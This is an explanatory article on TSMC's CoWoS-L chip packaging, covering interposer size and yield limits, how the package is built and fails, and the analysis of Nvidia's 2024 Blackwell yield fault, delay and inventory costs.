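# TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging and the production ramp of Nvidia's Blackwell

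## Why large AI chips outgrew the one-piece silicon interposer

CoWoS-L is a chip-packaging method developed by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the contract manufacturer of Nvidia's processors. CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". The L version connects several large chips and stacks of memory in one package with small silicon bridges set in a moulded layer. The older S version uses a single slab of silicon in place of that layer. The first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L was Blackwell, the graphics processor (GPU) for AI work that Nvidia announced in 2024. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that packaging problems were limiting Blackwell's supply by August of that year.

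### Dies, memory and the wires between them

A die is one piece of silicon from a processed wafer. A lithography scanner prints its circuits by shining light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. The largest area the scanner can expose in one shot is called the reticle limit. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 TSMC paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues, defines it as 25.52 by 32.52 mm, or about 830 mm². WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Announces 2x Reticle CoWoS For Next-Gen 5nm HPC Applications* gives 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², so sizes in "reticles" from different sources do not match exactly.

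Nvidia's largest GPUs had been close to this limit for years. Tirumala and Wong (2024) list die areas of 815 mm² for Volta, 826 mm² for Ampere and 814 mm² for Hopper in their Hot Chips conference talk, *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*. They explain that Nvidia built such large dies because communication within a die is denser, faster and uses less energy than any link between dies. Blackwell has more than 1,600 mm² of silicon, too much for a scanner to print as one die, so Nvidia made two dies, each close to the limit, and joined them.

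The GPU also needs fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor in the same package and exchanges data with it over many wires, each fairly slow. Each HBM3E stack has 1,024 data wires, and the standards body JEDEC doubled that to 2,048 for HBM4 in 2025. Blackwell has eight HBM3E stacks with a combined bandwidth of 8 TB/s. That takes 8,192 data wires at roughly 7.8 Gb/s each, plus wires for power, ground and control. The link between the two GPU dies carries another 10 TB/s across a single edge, which would take about 10,000 more data wires at the same speed.

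An ordinary package has no room for so many connections. Its chips sit on the package substrate, an organic board that connects them to the circuit board below. They attach to the substrate through C4 bumps, which are solder joints 150 to 200 µm apart. Microbumps are finer joints, 30 to 60 µm apart. A square millimetre holds about 44 bumps at a spacing of 150 µm and nearly 500 at 45 µm. Iff, Bruggmann and colleagues (2025) estimate in *PlaceIT* that microbumps on silicon allow about ten times as many wires between dies as a bare substrate does. Without microbumps, designers have to send the data through a few narrow links, which easily become a bottleneck.

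The interposer solves this by adding a layer of fine wiring between the dies and the substrate. Microbumps connect it to the dies, and C4 bumps connect it to the substrate. A passive interposer has no transistors to boost a signal as it weakens along a wire, so links must be short. Iff and colleagues put the maximum length at 2 to 4 mm. Memory stacks must therefore sit right next to the GPU, and the two GPU dies must lie edge to edge. All of them need interposer beneath them, so each extra die or stack makes the interposer bigger.

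### The silicon slab and its limits

In CoWoS-S the interposer is one piece of silicon. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the manufacturing process. TSMC etches holes partway into a blank wafer, fills them with copper to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias, and builds layers of copper wiring on top. It then places tested GPU and memory dies on the wafer and fills the gaps around them with resin. Next, it turns the wafer over and grinds it down to about 100 µm to expose the lower ends of the vias. Finally, it adds the C4 bumps, saws the wafer into separate modules and mounts each one on a substrate.

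This worked well for a decade. According to TSMC's *CoWoS®* page, volume production began in 2012, the year of the first customer product, a programmable chip from Xilinx. Its interposer had more than 200,000 microbumps, according to lecture slides hosted by the engineering society IEEE. Interposers then grew with the demand for memory. *TSMC Packaging Technologies for Chiplets and 3D* (Yu, 2021) shows them growing from 1.5 reticles with four HBM stacks to 2 reticles with six and 3 reticles with eight. Nvidia's A100 GPU, with six stacks, had an interposer of about 1,600 mm², according to TechSearch International (2025).

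TSMC now gives the maximum size for CoWoS-S as 3.3 reticles, about 2,700 mm², and recommends its other CoWoS variants for anything larger. In 2024, Patel and his co-authors at SemiAnalysis put the practical limit at around 3.5 reticles, the size they attribute to AMD's MI300 accelerator. Several difficulties arise at about that size.

One reason is the reticle limit, which applies to interposers as much as to processors. TSMC gets round it with mask stitching, in which the scanner prints neighbouring fields with different masks and the wires have to join up where the fields meet. In March 2020, TSMC announced the first 2-reticle interposer, developed with Broadcom and measuring about 1,700 mm² (TSMC, 2020). A 3-reticle interposer takes four masks. Hu and colleagues write that using more than four would slow production a great deal, and that alignment errors at the field boundaries are already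 hard to control.

Silicon is also brittle. Patel and colleagues consider this the main obstacle, because a very thin interposer becomes harder to handle as it gets wider.

Fewer large interposers also fit on each wafer. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 cm², enough by area alone for 28 interposers of 25 cm² (3 reticles) or 21 of 33 cm² (4 reticles). The real counts are lower because rectangles leave gaps at the wafer's round edge, and larger rectangles leave larger gaps. CoWoS-L has the same problem because TSMC builds those interposers on round wafers too. The market-research firm TrendForce expected Blackwell's larger interposer to reduce the number per wafer. However, CoWoS-L changes how much finely patterned silicon each interposer contains, which matters because of defects.

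### How defects punish area

Particles and process faults land on a wafer more or less at random. Suppose that a wafer has on average *D* fatal defects per square centimetre and that a piece of it covers *A* square centimetres. The piece then collects *A·D* defects on average. If the defects fall independently of one another, the chance that it collects none, which is its yield *Y*, is

Y = exp(−A·D)

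Doubling the area of a silicon interposer squares its yield, so if 80% are usable at one size, only 64% are usable at twice that size.

The example here takes *D* = 0.01 defects per cm². That value is an assumption for illustration and does not come from TSMC.

| Piece of silicon | Area | A·D | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interposer of 3 reticles | 25 cm² | 0.25 | about 78% |
| Interposer of 4 reticles | 33 cm² | 0.33 | about 72% |
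| One bridge | 1 cm² | 0.01 | about 99% |

*Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (Watson, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute imec, gives a more pessimistic estimate for a package resembling AMD's MI300X. Watson and colleagues assumed 0.1 defects per cm² but counted only 15% of the interposer's area as vulnerable, which gives an effective *D* of 0.015. They used Murphy's formula, Y = [(1 − exp(−A·D)) / (A·D)]², which allows for defect density that varies from place to place. Their baseline interposer yields 64.9%, one with 25% more area yields 58.5%, and one of about seven reticles, twice the baseline, yields 43.5%. These, too, are model results. Watson and colleagues think real passive interposers probably do better, since small particles do not break wide wires, but they also left out stitching and warpage, which would lower the yield. The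 true figure for a large CoWoS-S interposer could be well above or below 70%, but larger interposers would still yield less than smaller ones.

Bridges improve yield mainly because TSMC can discard the bad ones before use. Hu and colleagues specify known-good bridges, meaning dies that have already passed their tests, so a defect wastes only one small die, not the whole interposer. Their trial interposer contained more than ten bridges. If ten untested bridges each had a 99% chance of working, all ten would work only about 90% of the time.

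Defects also limit the area of the deep-trench capacitors that TSMC etches into the silicon to steady the supply voltage. Hu and colleagues put the limit at around 300 mm² on any single piece of silicon. A package with several bridges can exceed that total because each bridge can carry its own capacitors.

None of this covers packaging yield, the share of packages that survive assembly. Watson and colleagues assume a 99% success rate for each part placed on the interposer, which gives a packaging yield of 88.6% for twelve parts. CoWoS-L is also subject to this kind of loss, and it adds the steps of placing the bridges and moulding around them.

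### Bridges and the polymer alternative

A package needs dense wiring only in the strips where two dies face each other. Intel was the first to announce a product based on this idea, the Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB), in August 2014. EMIB is a small silicon die inside the package that replaces a full silicon interposer. Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* (2025) dates high-volume manufacturing to 2017. Intel glues the bridges into cavities in the substrate, so the package has no interposer at all, and the dies need fine bumps only above a bridge.

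TSMC announced its own bridge, the local silicon interconnect (LSI), at its technology symposium in August 2020. *TSMC's Version of EMIB is 'LSI'* (Frumusanu, 2020) reported that CoWoS-L was then in pre-qualification, and that TSMC expected it to offer more bandwidth than CoWoS-R at a lower cost than CoWoS-S. Unlike Intel, TSMC kept the interposer and put the bridges inside it.

CoWoS-R replaces the silicon interposer with a redistribution layer (RDL), which is copper wiring in polymer, with lines 2 µm wide and 2 µm apart. TSMC has produced it in volume since 2023. Silicon dies and an organic substrate expand by different amounts as they heat up, and the flexible polymer between them reduces the strain on the C4 bumps. TSMC chose CoWoS-R for a recent liquid-cooling experiment with four logic dies and eight HBM stacks on a 3.3-reticle interposer, partly because it tolerates warping better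 (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*).

The drawback of CoWoS-R is its lower wiring density. Its 2 µm lines and spaces allow 250 wires per millimetre in each layer, while the finest bridge wiring in the paper by Hu and colleagues, at 0.8 µm, allows 625. Electrical noise is also a problem. SemiAnalysis reported that customers could run HBM3 at 6.4 Gb/s per wire only on an improved version, CoWoS-R+, with extra capacitors. Fast memory is still possible over coarse wiring. Ahmad and colleagues describe a Marvell design that reaches 4.1 TB/s per stack over 2 µm lines, but it needs a custom base die under the memory and shortens the connection from 6.5 mm to 1.5 mm, so it isn't an option for a GPU that uses standard HBM.

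| | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-R | CoWoS-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interposer material | One piece of silicon | Copper RDL in polymer | Moulding compound with silicon bridges and RDL |
| Finest wiring | Sub-micron; 0.4 µm in the Xilinx product, according to the IEEE slides | 2 µm lines and spaces | 0.8 µm lines and spaces in the bridges, as Hu and colleagues describe them; coarser RDL elsewhere |
| Size limit | 3.3 reticles according to TSMC; about 3.5 in SemiAnalysis's 2024 estimate | Recommended by TSMC above 3.3 reticles; test package at 3.3 | 3.5 reticles in the first version |
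| Start of volume production | 2012 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Strengths | Dense wiring everywhere; long production record | Flexible; protects C4 bumps; cheaper than silicon | Dense wiring where dies meet; no mask stitching; small bridges with high yield |
| Costs | Stitching, brittleness, and defect losses that grow with area | Coarse wiring; more electrical noise | More complex assembly; exact bridge placement; materials that expand differently |

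Size alone probably did not force Blackwell off the one-piece silicon interposer. The first CoWoS-L interposer was only slightly larger than the CoWoS-S maximum, and TSMC had already qualified CoWoS-S for three logic dies, one more than Blackwell has, with eight HBM stacks (Hu et al.). But the one-piece interposer had almost no room left to grow, and Nvidia's later designs would need more. TSMC wrote in its 2024 annual report that its development focus had moved to CoWoS-L and that it had begun work on a 5.5-reticle version. By April 2026, it was producing CoWoS at 5.5 reticles and planning a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks (TSMC, 2026).

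## How a CoWoS-L package is built and where it can fail

TSMC builds a CoWoS-L package on a carrier wafer, a flat temporary support. It forms the interposer on the carrier, mounts the GPU and memory dies on top of the interposer, and saws the modules apart near the end. The 2023 paper by Hu and colleagues describes the sequence for a trial package.

### From carrier wafer to finished package

1. TSMC forms copper posts on the carrier wafer. These are through-insulator vias (TIVs), which will carry power and signals vertically through the interposer.
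2. It places the tested bridges among the posts.
3. It fills the gaps with moulding compound, a resin that hardens when heated, and polishes the surface flat.
4. It adds one layer of RDL on the front side, which links the posts and bridges to the microbumps above.
5. It bonds the GPU and HBM dies to this layer through microbumps. Underfill, a liquid resin, then flows around the joints and hardens, and a second round of moulding encloses the dies.
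6. It removes the carrier, adds another RDL layer on the exposed back side, and forms the C4 bumps.
7. It saws the wafer into modules and attaches each one to a package substrate, with either a stiffening ring around the edge or a lid over the top.

Hu and colleagues call this order "chip last", and it limits how much is wasted when something goes wrong. Up to step 4, a faulty site on the wafer contains only a few small bridges, some copper and some resin. If TSMC finds the fault at that stage, it can avoid putting GPU or memory dies there. In some other processes, the manufacturer moulds the processor dies first and builds the wiring over them, so a broken wire wastes the processor too. TSMC tests the bridges beforehand because it cannot remove one once the resin has set.

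The order does not remove the risk entirely. The back-side RDL, C4 bumps, sawing and substrate attachment all come after bonding. For Blackwell, a fatal error in any of those steps wastes two GPU dies and eight memory stacks.

Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), a Taiwanese packaging company, uses a process very similar to TSMC's. *Using FEM Simulation to Predict the Mechanical and Thermal Performance* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes SPIL bridges about 50 µm thick beneath GPU-type dies about 700 µm thick, and also reports what went wrong during development.

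### Two kinds of bridge

Every bridge starts as silicon with through-silicon vias and a first layer of copper. TSMC then adds one of two kinds of wiring. LSI-1 has copper lines set in glass, as on an ordinary chip. The lines are at least 0.8 µm wide, at least 0.8 µm apart and 2 µm thick. LSI-2 has copper lines set in a polymer. These are at least 2 µm wide, at least 2 µm apart and 2.3 µm thick.

LSI-1 fits two and a half times as many wires into each layer as LSI-2, but it loses more of the signal. At minimum width, an LSI-1 line has a cross-section of 1.6 µm² and an LSI-2 line 4.6 µm², so the LSI-1 line should have nearly three times the resistance per millimetre. Hu and colleagues also measured weaker transmission through LSI-1 at high frequencies. Designers can therefore use LSI-1 for short links that need as many wires as possible and LSI-2 for links that need fewer wires and a cleaner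 signal, even within the same package.

TSMC now describes its bridges as having several layers of sub-micron copper, with the same metal types and wire spacings as CoWoS-S. This description matches LSI-1 more closely than LSI-2. TSMC can also reuse one bridge design in several products.

Bridges contain through-silicon vias so that power and signals can reach the dies directly above them. Without these vias, current for that part of the die has to come in from the side. Lin and colleagues cite an improvement of about 50% in power delivery from adding them to SPIL's bridges. Elsewhere in the interposer, through-interposer vias (TIVs) carry power and signals, with less high-frequency signal loss than a path through silicon.

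### Capacitors in the interposer

A GPU's demand for current can jump within nanoseconds when many circuits switch at once. The supply voltage then dips until more current arrives from outside the package. The deep-trench capacitors in the bridges are close enough to the dies to supply charge in the meantime. Thin films line the capacitors' trenches, providing a large capacitor area on a small piece of silicon.

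Hu and colleagues measured a capacitance density of about 1,100 nF per square millimetre. That is three times the density of TSMC's first deep-trench capacitors and more than 50 times that of a flat metal capacitor. At this density, the 300 mm² of capacitors that TSMC can safely put on one piece of silicon would provide 330 µF.

An illustrative calculation gives a sense of the effect. Suppose that a GPU draws an extra 100 A for 10 ns, which takes 1 µC of charge. The voltage dip is the charge divided by the capacitance:

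ΔV = I·t / C = (100 A × 10 ns) / 330 µF ≈ 3 mV

With one-fiftieth of the capacitance, the dip would be about 150 mV, which is large for a chip that runs on less than a volt. Real dips are larger because the wiring between the capacitor and the circuit has resistance and inductance. In earlier TSMC work that Hu and colleagues cite, the first generation of these capacitors reduced the initial voltage dip by 72%.

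CoWoS-L can also hold stand-alone capacitor dies under the processor where no bridge is needed. For comparison, Ahmad and colleagues report that Intel has disclosed a capacitance density of 500 nF/mm² for the capacitors in EMIB-T, the newest version of its bridge.

### The Blackwell package

The teardown firm TechInsights examined a Blackwell package taken from a Supermicro server. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) identifies two GPU dies close to the reticle limit and eight HBM3E memory stacks from SK hynix, all on a CoWoS-L interposer. The package was Nvidia's first of this type to use bridges. In a later post, TechInsights (2025) added that each stack has eight memory dies on top of a controller die. The package therefore contains 74 dies above the interposer, but TSMC places only ten parts because each memory stack arrives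 assembled.

Nvidia calls the link between the GPU dies the High-Bandwidth Interface, or NV-HBI. Its 10 TB/s bandwidth is the total for both directions, according to Tirumala and Wong. The link is coherent, meaning the hardware keeps the two dies' copies of data consistent. Software can therefore treat the pair as one GPU, as NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025) explains for the later version of the chip.

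Reading memory attached to the other die is still slower than reading it locally. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on eight B300 (Blackwell Ultra) GPUs in *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs*. When each read had to wait for the previous one, a read from the other die's HBM took about 193 ns longer than a local read. When they streamed large amounts of data, reads across the link reached about 73% of the local bandwidth.

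The penalty nearly disappears for data that a die reads repeatedly, because the die keeps a copy in its own cache. These measurements cover the whole path through caches, controllers and on-die wiring. The bridges are only a few millimetres across, so they probably account for little of the delay.

### What TSMC's reliability test covered

Hu and colleagues' trial package had a 43 by 58 mm interposer (about 2,500 mm²) on a 70 by 76 mm substrate. It carried three logic dies and eight HBM stacks, with more than ten bridges underneath.

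Hu and colleagues checked the connections with daisy chains, which are circuits that run through many joints in series. One broken joint interrupts the chain, and a cracked one raises its resistance. One chain ran through up to 100 microbumps, another through hundreds of vias in the bridges, and a third through more than 50 TIVs. A fourth tested C4 bumps at the die corners, where the stress is highest.

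After a preliminary moisture treatment, the packages went through three tests:

- 1,500 cycles between −40 and 125 °C
- 264 hours at 110 °C and 85% relative humidity, without power
- 1,500 hours at 150 °C

The resistance of the chains did not change significantly, and the package passed all the JEDEC qualification tests. This is good evidence that a well-made CoWoS-L package lasts. It is much less useful for judging yield in volume production, because reliability tests leave out packages that failed during assembly. A test chamber also heats the whole package fairly evenly, while a working Blackwell GPU produces up to 1,200 W, much of it in two dies.

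The number of samples matters too. If a fraction *p* of packages would fail a test, the chance that *n* packages all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2009) tabulates what a test without failures can establish at 90% confidence:

| Packages tested, all passing | Failure rates above this are ruled out |
|---|---|
| 22 | 10% |
| 76 | 3% |
| 230 | 1% |

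The same standard normally requires 75 units for the heat-storage test but allows 25 for a unique and expensive component. If all 25 pass, the formula rules out only failure rates above about 9%. The text of Hu and colleagues' paper gives no sample count.

In another 2023 TSMC paper, *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, Hou, Lee and colleagues tried out a structure for still larger CoWoS-L packages. They put only one or two samples through each of their longer tests and described the results as preliminary. The 2022 edition of JEDEC's qualification standard repeats an older caution that predicting failure rates usually takes more samples than qualification does.

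### Thermal mismatch and warpage

The coefficient of thermal expansion (CTE), written α, is the fraction by which a material expands per degree of heating, usually given in parts per million (ppm). *Full-Scale GPU-Accelerated Transient EM-Thermal-Mechanical Co-Simulation for Early-Stage Design of Advanced Packages* (2026) uses 2.6 ppm/K for silicon, 17 for copper and 25 for solder. An organic substrate expands several times as much as silicon.

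If two layers could expand freely from a common centre, the gap that opens between them at a distance *L* would be

gap = Δα·ΔT·L

where Δα is the difference in CTE and ΔT the change in temperature. As an illustration, take a difference of 12 ppm/K between silicon and substrate, a change of 200 K, and a point 25 mm from the centre. The temperature change is roughly the drop from the point where solder hardens to room temperature.

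12 × 10⁻⁶ /K × 200 K × 25 mm = 0.06 mm = 60 µm

That is two-fifths of the 150 µm spacing between C4 bumps. Solder and underfill keep the layers from sliding past each other, so the package has to absorb the difference by bending, straining the solder joints, and stretching the underfill and polymer layers. The difference grows with distance from the centre. At a corner of the trial interposer, 36 mm out, the same assumptions give about 87 µm.

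Warpage, or bending, causes problems at several stages. Lin and colleagues note that machines can handle only a limited amount of bending in a wafer. When a bent module meets the substrate, some C4 bumps may not touch their pads, and others may be squeezed into their neighbours. The finished package must then be flat enough to solder to a circuit board. Hou and colleagues list both the joining and the flatness problems, along with warping of the substrate itself, among the main challenges for packages with interposers.

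Hu and colleagues at TSMC write that the bridges and moulding compound in CoWoS-L's interposer together act as a buffer, reducing the stress between the silicon dies on top and the substrate below. But Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write that embedding several bridges in an organic interposer can itself create a CTE mismatch and make the package warp.

Both can be right, because the stress and the bending arise partly in different places. In CoWoS-L, as in CoWoS-R, compliant material under the dies can protect the C4 bumps. But the dies in CoWoS-L sit on silicon, copper and resin, which expand at different rates, whereas the microbumps in CoWoS-S join silicon to silicon, and the two sides expand together.

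Experience with SPIL's bridge packages supports both sides. According to a 2021 report in Chip Scale Review, a fan-out package with embedded bridges had less residual stress than one with a silicon interposer, and lasted through twice as much temperature cycling without a failure. But Lin and colleagues found that SPIL's wafers bent into a saddle shape after the second moulding, badly enough to interfere with handling. The top dies were arranged in rows, which made the wafer less stiff in one direction than the other.

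SPIL reduced the bending by rearranging the modules on the wafer and choosing moulding compounds with better-matched CTEs. The moulding compound in its earlier bridge packages had also cracked at the corners of the dies during thermal cycling. In simulations, a ring-shaped heat sink and a substrate core with a lower CTE reduced both warpage and stress.

Solutions like these depend on the layout. TSMC's trial package had three logic dies, while Blackwell has two very large ones, so the materials and dimensions that kept the trial package flat might not suit Blackwell.

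### Placement errors

A bridge has to line up with the dies on both sides of it. TSMC fixes its position before moulding, but the resin can shift the bridge slightly while flowing and hardening. Ahmad and colleagues describe an Intel test bridge 18 mm long. If a bridge of that length were rotated by just 0.05°, its ends would be about 8 µm out of place, a large error when microbumps are only 30 to 60 µm apart. Patel and colleagues consider accuracy most important for the bridges between the two GPU dies, since these carry the 10 TB/s link.

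Placement losses compound, as in the twelve-part estimate by Watson and colleagues. Suppose a package needs 22 placements, ten for GPU and memory parts and an assumed twelve for bridges. If one bad placement ruins the package and errors are independent, the yield is the success rate of a single placement raised to the power of 22.

| Success rate per placement | Packages with all 22 correct |
|---|---|
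| 99.9% | about 98% |
| 99% | about 80% |

Nine extra errors per thousand placements raise the loss from one package in fifty to one in five. Real errors may also come in runs, for instance when a machine drifts out of alignment, so a new production line can do worse than its average for weeks. By May 2026, after about two years of CoWoS-L production, CoWoS yields were above 98%, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. In this simple model, a package with 22 placements can reach that yield only if at least 99.9% of placements succeed and almost nothing else causes losses.

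The same numbers can be used to estimate how many dies the chip-last order saves. At 99% per placement, about 11 of every 100 interposers would have at least one misplaced bridge. If TSMC found those 11 and left them empty, it would fill the other 89 and get about 80 good packages, losing around nine sets of GPU and memory dies. If it found none, it would fill all 100 and lose about 20 sets. The actual saving depends on whether TSMC can detect a displaced bridge before bonding. Some faults may appear only when the GPU dies are in place and the link between them can run.

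## The Blackwell yield fault and delay of 2024

TSMC was preparing Blackwell for mass production in the summer of 2024 when news came out that too few of the chips worked. Nvidia later confirmed the low yield, changed a mask for the GPU die to raise it, and accepted responsibility. In those statements, it did not say which part of the design was at fault. The more detailed explanations come from analysts and anonymous sources, who disagree with each other.

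### From announcement to ramp

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced Blackwell in March 2024. According to Quartz, he said on an earnings call in May that he expected it to start shipping in the second quarter. He meant the second quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2025, which ended on 28 July 2024. The fourth quarter of that fiscal year ran from late October 2024 to late January 2025.

Engineers may already have known of a problem by May. In October, the technology news site The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Nvidia's own tests in the weeks after the announcement had shown Blackwell chips failing in the high-voltage environments common in data centres. It is unclear what "high voltage" meant here. A GPU's circuits run on less than a volt, so the phrase could refer to the top of their operating range or to the power supply in the server.

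The Information first reported the delay on 2 August, citing two unnamed people who help produce the chip and its server hardware. They said design flaws would delay Blackwell by three months or more, with no large shipments before the first quarter of 2025. Nvidia had told Microsoft of the delay that week, according to Wong's *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (2024). Bisnow's *Nvidia Chip Delay Could Slow Big Tech’s AI Data Center Push* adds that TSMC engineers found the flaw in the last stages before mass production. Google had ordered more than 400,000 units of one version. Microsoft had ordered up to 65,000 GPUs and wanted some of them running for OpenAI by January 2025.

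The two accounts differ on whether Nvidia found the fault in spring or TSMC found it in summer. Early samples may have shown an electrical weakness whose effect on yield became clear only when TSMC made more chips. There may also have been two separate faults.

Nvidia first responded that production was "on track to ramp in the second half" (Business Day, 2024). On 28 August, it disclosed in its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2025 Results* that it had changed the GPU mask to improve yield, that customers had received samples in the second quarter, and that the production ramp would begin in the fourth.

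On the earnings call that day, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked whether anything had changed in the packaging too. Huang answered only about the mask, saying that the change was complete and "there were no functional changes necessary", according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*. Later in the call, he clarified that products would ship in the fourth quarter, and that he had not meant production would only start then (Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024)).

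The size of the delay depends on which earlier schedule is used for comparison. Fortune (2024) described the new date as consistent with Nvidia's earlier promise of shipments in the second half of the year, though late in that period. Production shipments slipped by two quarters from the schedule Huang gave in May.

Huang spoke most directly about the flaw on 23 October, when he was in Denmark to launch a supercomputer. "We had a design flaw in Blackwell," he said. The chip worked, he explained, but the flaw had lowered its yield. "It was 100% Nvidia's fault." He credited TSMC with helping Nvidia recover and dismissed reports of tension between the companies as "fake news", according to Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee's *Nvidia’s design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says* (2024). Nvidia's fourth quarter and the production ramp both began five days later.

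### Rival explanations

Much of the public technical detail comes from an article that Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published on 4 August, two days after the first report of the delay. They describe several problems, two of which they label as rumours: a redesign of the bridges, and a redesign of the top few metal layers and the "bump out" of the GPU die.

A processor die has its transistors at the bottom and a stack of copper wiring above them. The upper layers contain the thickest wires, which distribute power and carry signals over long distances. The bump-out is the arrangement of the microbumps on top of this stack. A weakness in the power wiring could explain why chips failed at high voltage, though no public evidence links the two. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* also places the flaw in the processor die, but does not specify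 whether it is in the upper wiring or the transistors.

The evidence for the bridge rumour is weak. Nvidia did not mention the bridges when it discussed the fault in August and October. The rumour is still plausible, because an error in the design of the bridges between the two GPU dies could affect every package.

Patel and colleagues list warpage from thermal mismatch among the issues that came up during the ramp. 3D InCites, a trade publication on chip packaging, reported an allegation that this warpage had led to system failures, and that Nvidia had redesigned the top metal layers and bumps in response. This account resembles SemiAnalysis's so closely that it may not be independent confirmation.

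Patel and colleagues also point to a shortage of CoWoS-L capacity. TSMC had spent years building lines for CoWoS-S, and Nvidia moved its demand to CoWoS-L faster than TSMC could convert those lines. Nvidia and TSMC were aiming for more than a million chips a quarter.

People inside the two companies disagreed as well. According to Wallstreetcn's *Behind the delayed shipment of Blackwell* (2024), a summary of The Information's October article, some Nvidia engineers thought Blackwell's design was partly at fault, while others blamed TSMC's new packaging. Two TSMC employees complained that Nvidia had rushed production and left less time to solve problems than Apple, another large customer, usually did. The Nvidia engineers who criticised their own design are more credible than the others, who had a reason to blame the other company.

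### What the mask change can explain

Nvidia addressed the yield problem by changing the GPU mask, which alters only the GPU die. The bridges have their own masks, so the change would not correct a wiring error inside a bridge, and it would not give TSMC more packaging lines. Neither a faulty bridge nor a capacity shortage can therefore fully explain the yield problem.

A fault in the GPU die best explains the mask change, but the package could still have contributed to the yield problem. The GPU's masks determine where the microbumps sit and what metal lies under them. When a package bends, stress passes through the bumps into the upper wiring and the brittle insulation around it. Because of this effect, called chip-package interaction, a die can pass its tests on the wafer and then crack or lose a connection after assembly.

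Nvidia could have fixed such a problem in the GPU by moving bumps away from the most stressed areas, widening the pads beneath them, or strengthening the metal. Each of these changes requires new GPU masks but doesn't alter what the circuits compute. Huang's remark about functional changes is therefore consistent with either a packaging-related fault or an ordinary layout error unrelated to the package.

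The schedule is slightly easier to explain if Nvidia changed only the upper layers. TSMC builds a wafer from the transistors upwards, so it can hold partly finished wafers and complete them with new masks for the last layers. Changing the transistors would mean starting again with blank wafers, which takes months longer. The schedule is weak evidence, however, because Nvidia did not announce when it ordered the new mask.

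Huang had good reason to be generous to TSMC in his admission, because Nvidia depends on it for both its dies and their packaging, and he spoke a week after The Information's article about friction between the companies. But he was also telling investors that his own company had made an expensive mistake, which makes the admission more credible. The Next Platform made a similar argument about his August answer: if Nvidia had kept quiet about further problems, it would have risked trouble with investors and regulators.

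The admission is good evidence that Nvidia made a mistake in its part of the design, but weaker evidence about whether the new package exposed that mistake. A bump layout that works on a one-piece silicon interposer might fail on a moulded one, and Nvidia could still be at fault for not allowing for the difference. The most likely explanation is a layout error in the upper part of the GPU die, possibly one that mattered only in a CoWoS-L package. No company has confirmed which layers Nvidia changed.

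The capacity shortage was probably real, but it limited supply in a different way. If a fraction *Y* of assembled packages work, TSMC must start 1/*Y* packages for each good one. A million good packages would take about 1.1 million starts at a yield of 90%, and 1.7 million at 60%. These yields are illustrative, as Nvidia did not publish the real ones. Faults that appear only after assembly therefore use up scarce packaging capacity, while dies that fail on the wafer never reach the packaging line. If Blackwell's fault appeared only after assembly, it made the shortage worse.

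### Cooling and power in the racks

Nvidia also had trouble with the servers that hold the chips. Its GB200 NVL72 system puts 72 Blackwell GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack that draws about 125 kW. Patel and colleagues say a data-centre rack usually draws 12 to 20 kW. They list problems with power delivery, overheating, the supply of cooling parts, complex circuit boards, and leaks from the quick-disconnect fittings that join the coolant hoses.

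These problems, such as leaking hoses, arise after TSMC has finished the package. They can delay the installation of a rack, but they can't lower the yield of its GPUs, and a new GPU mask would not fix them. Patel and colleagues considered most of them minor and did not blame them for the cut in Blackwell volumes. Other parts could also have delayed complete systems. Huang said that a Blackwell computer needed seven newly designed chips, all of which had to enter production at the same time.

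### The financial cost

In its filing for the quarter to 28 July 2024, Nvidia recorded $908 million of inventory provisions, which it attributed primarily to "low-yielding Blackwell material". An inventory provision is a loss a company expects on stock it holds, and it lowers gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. The $908 million also covers commitments to buy more parts than Nvidia needed. Nvidia recovered a small amount by selling stock it had previously written down and by settling some of those commitments.

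| Period | New provisions | Recovered | Net reduction in gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to 30 July 2023 | $576 million | $84 million | 3.6 percentage points |
| Quarter to 28 July 2024 | $908 million | $85 million | 2.7 percentage points |
| Six months to 28 July 2024 | $1.3 billion | $199 million | 2.0 percentage points |

The 2024 provisions were larger in dollars than those of a year earlier but smaller relative to revenue, which had more than doubled to $30.0 billion. Gross margin fell from 78.4% in the first quarter of fiscal 2025 to 75.1% in the second, a drop of 3.3 points. The half-year figures imply that provisions had already lowered the margin by about 1.1 points in the first quarter, so their increase in the second accounts for around 1.6 points, or about half of the drop. Nvidia attributed the decline to both the provisions and a larger share of new products.

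The $908 million is only a rough measure of what the fault cost, because part of it was for other products and it excludes any losses after July. Nvidia also did not separate faulty dies from failed packages, so its accounts don't show where the fault lay.

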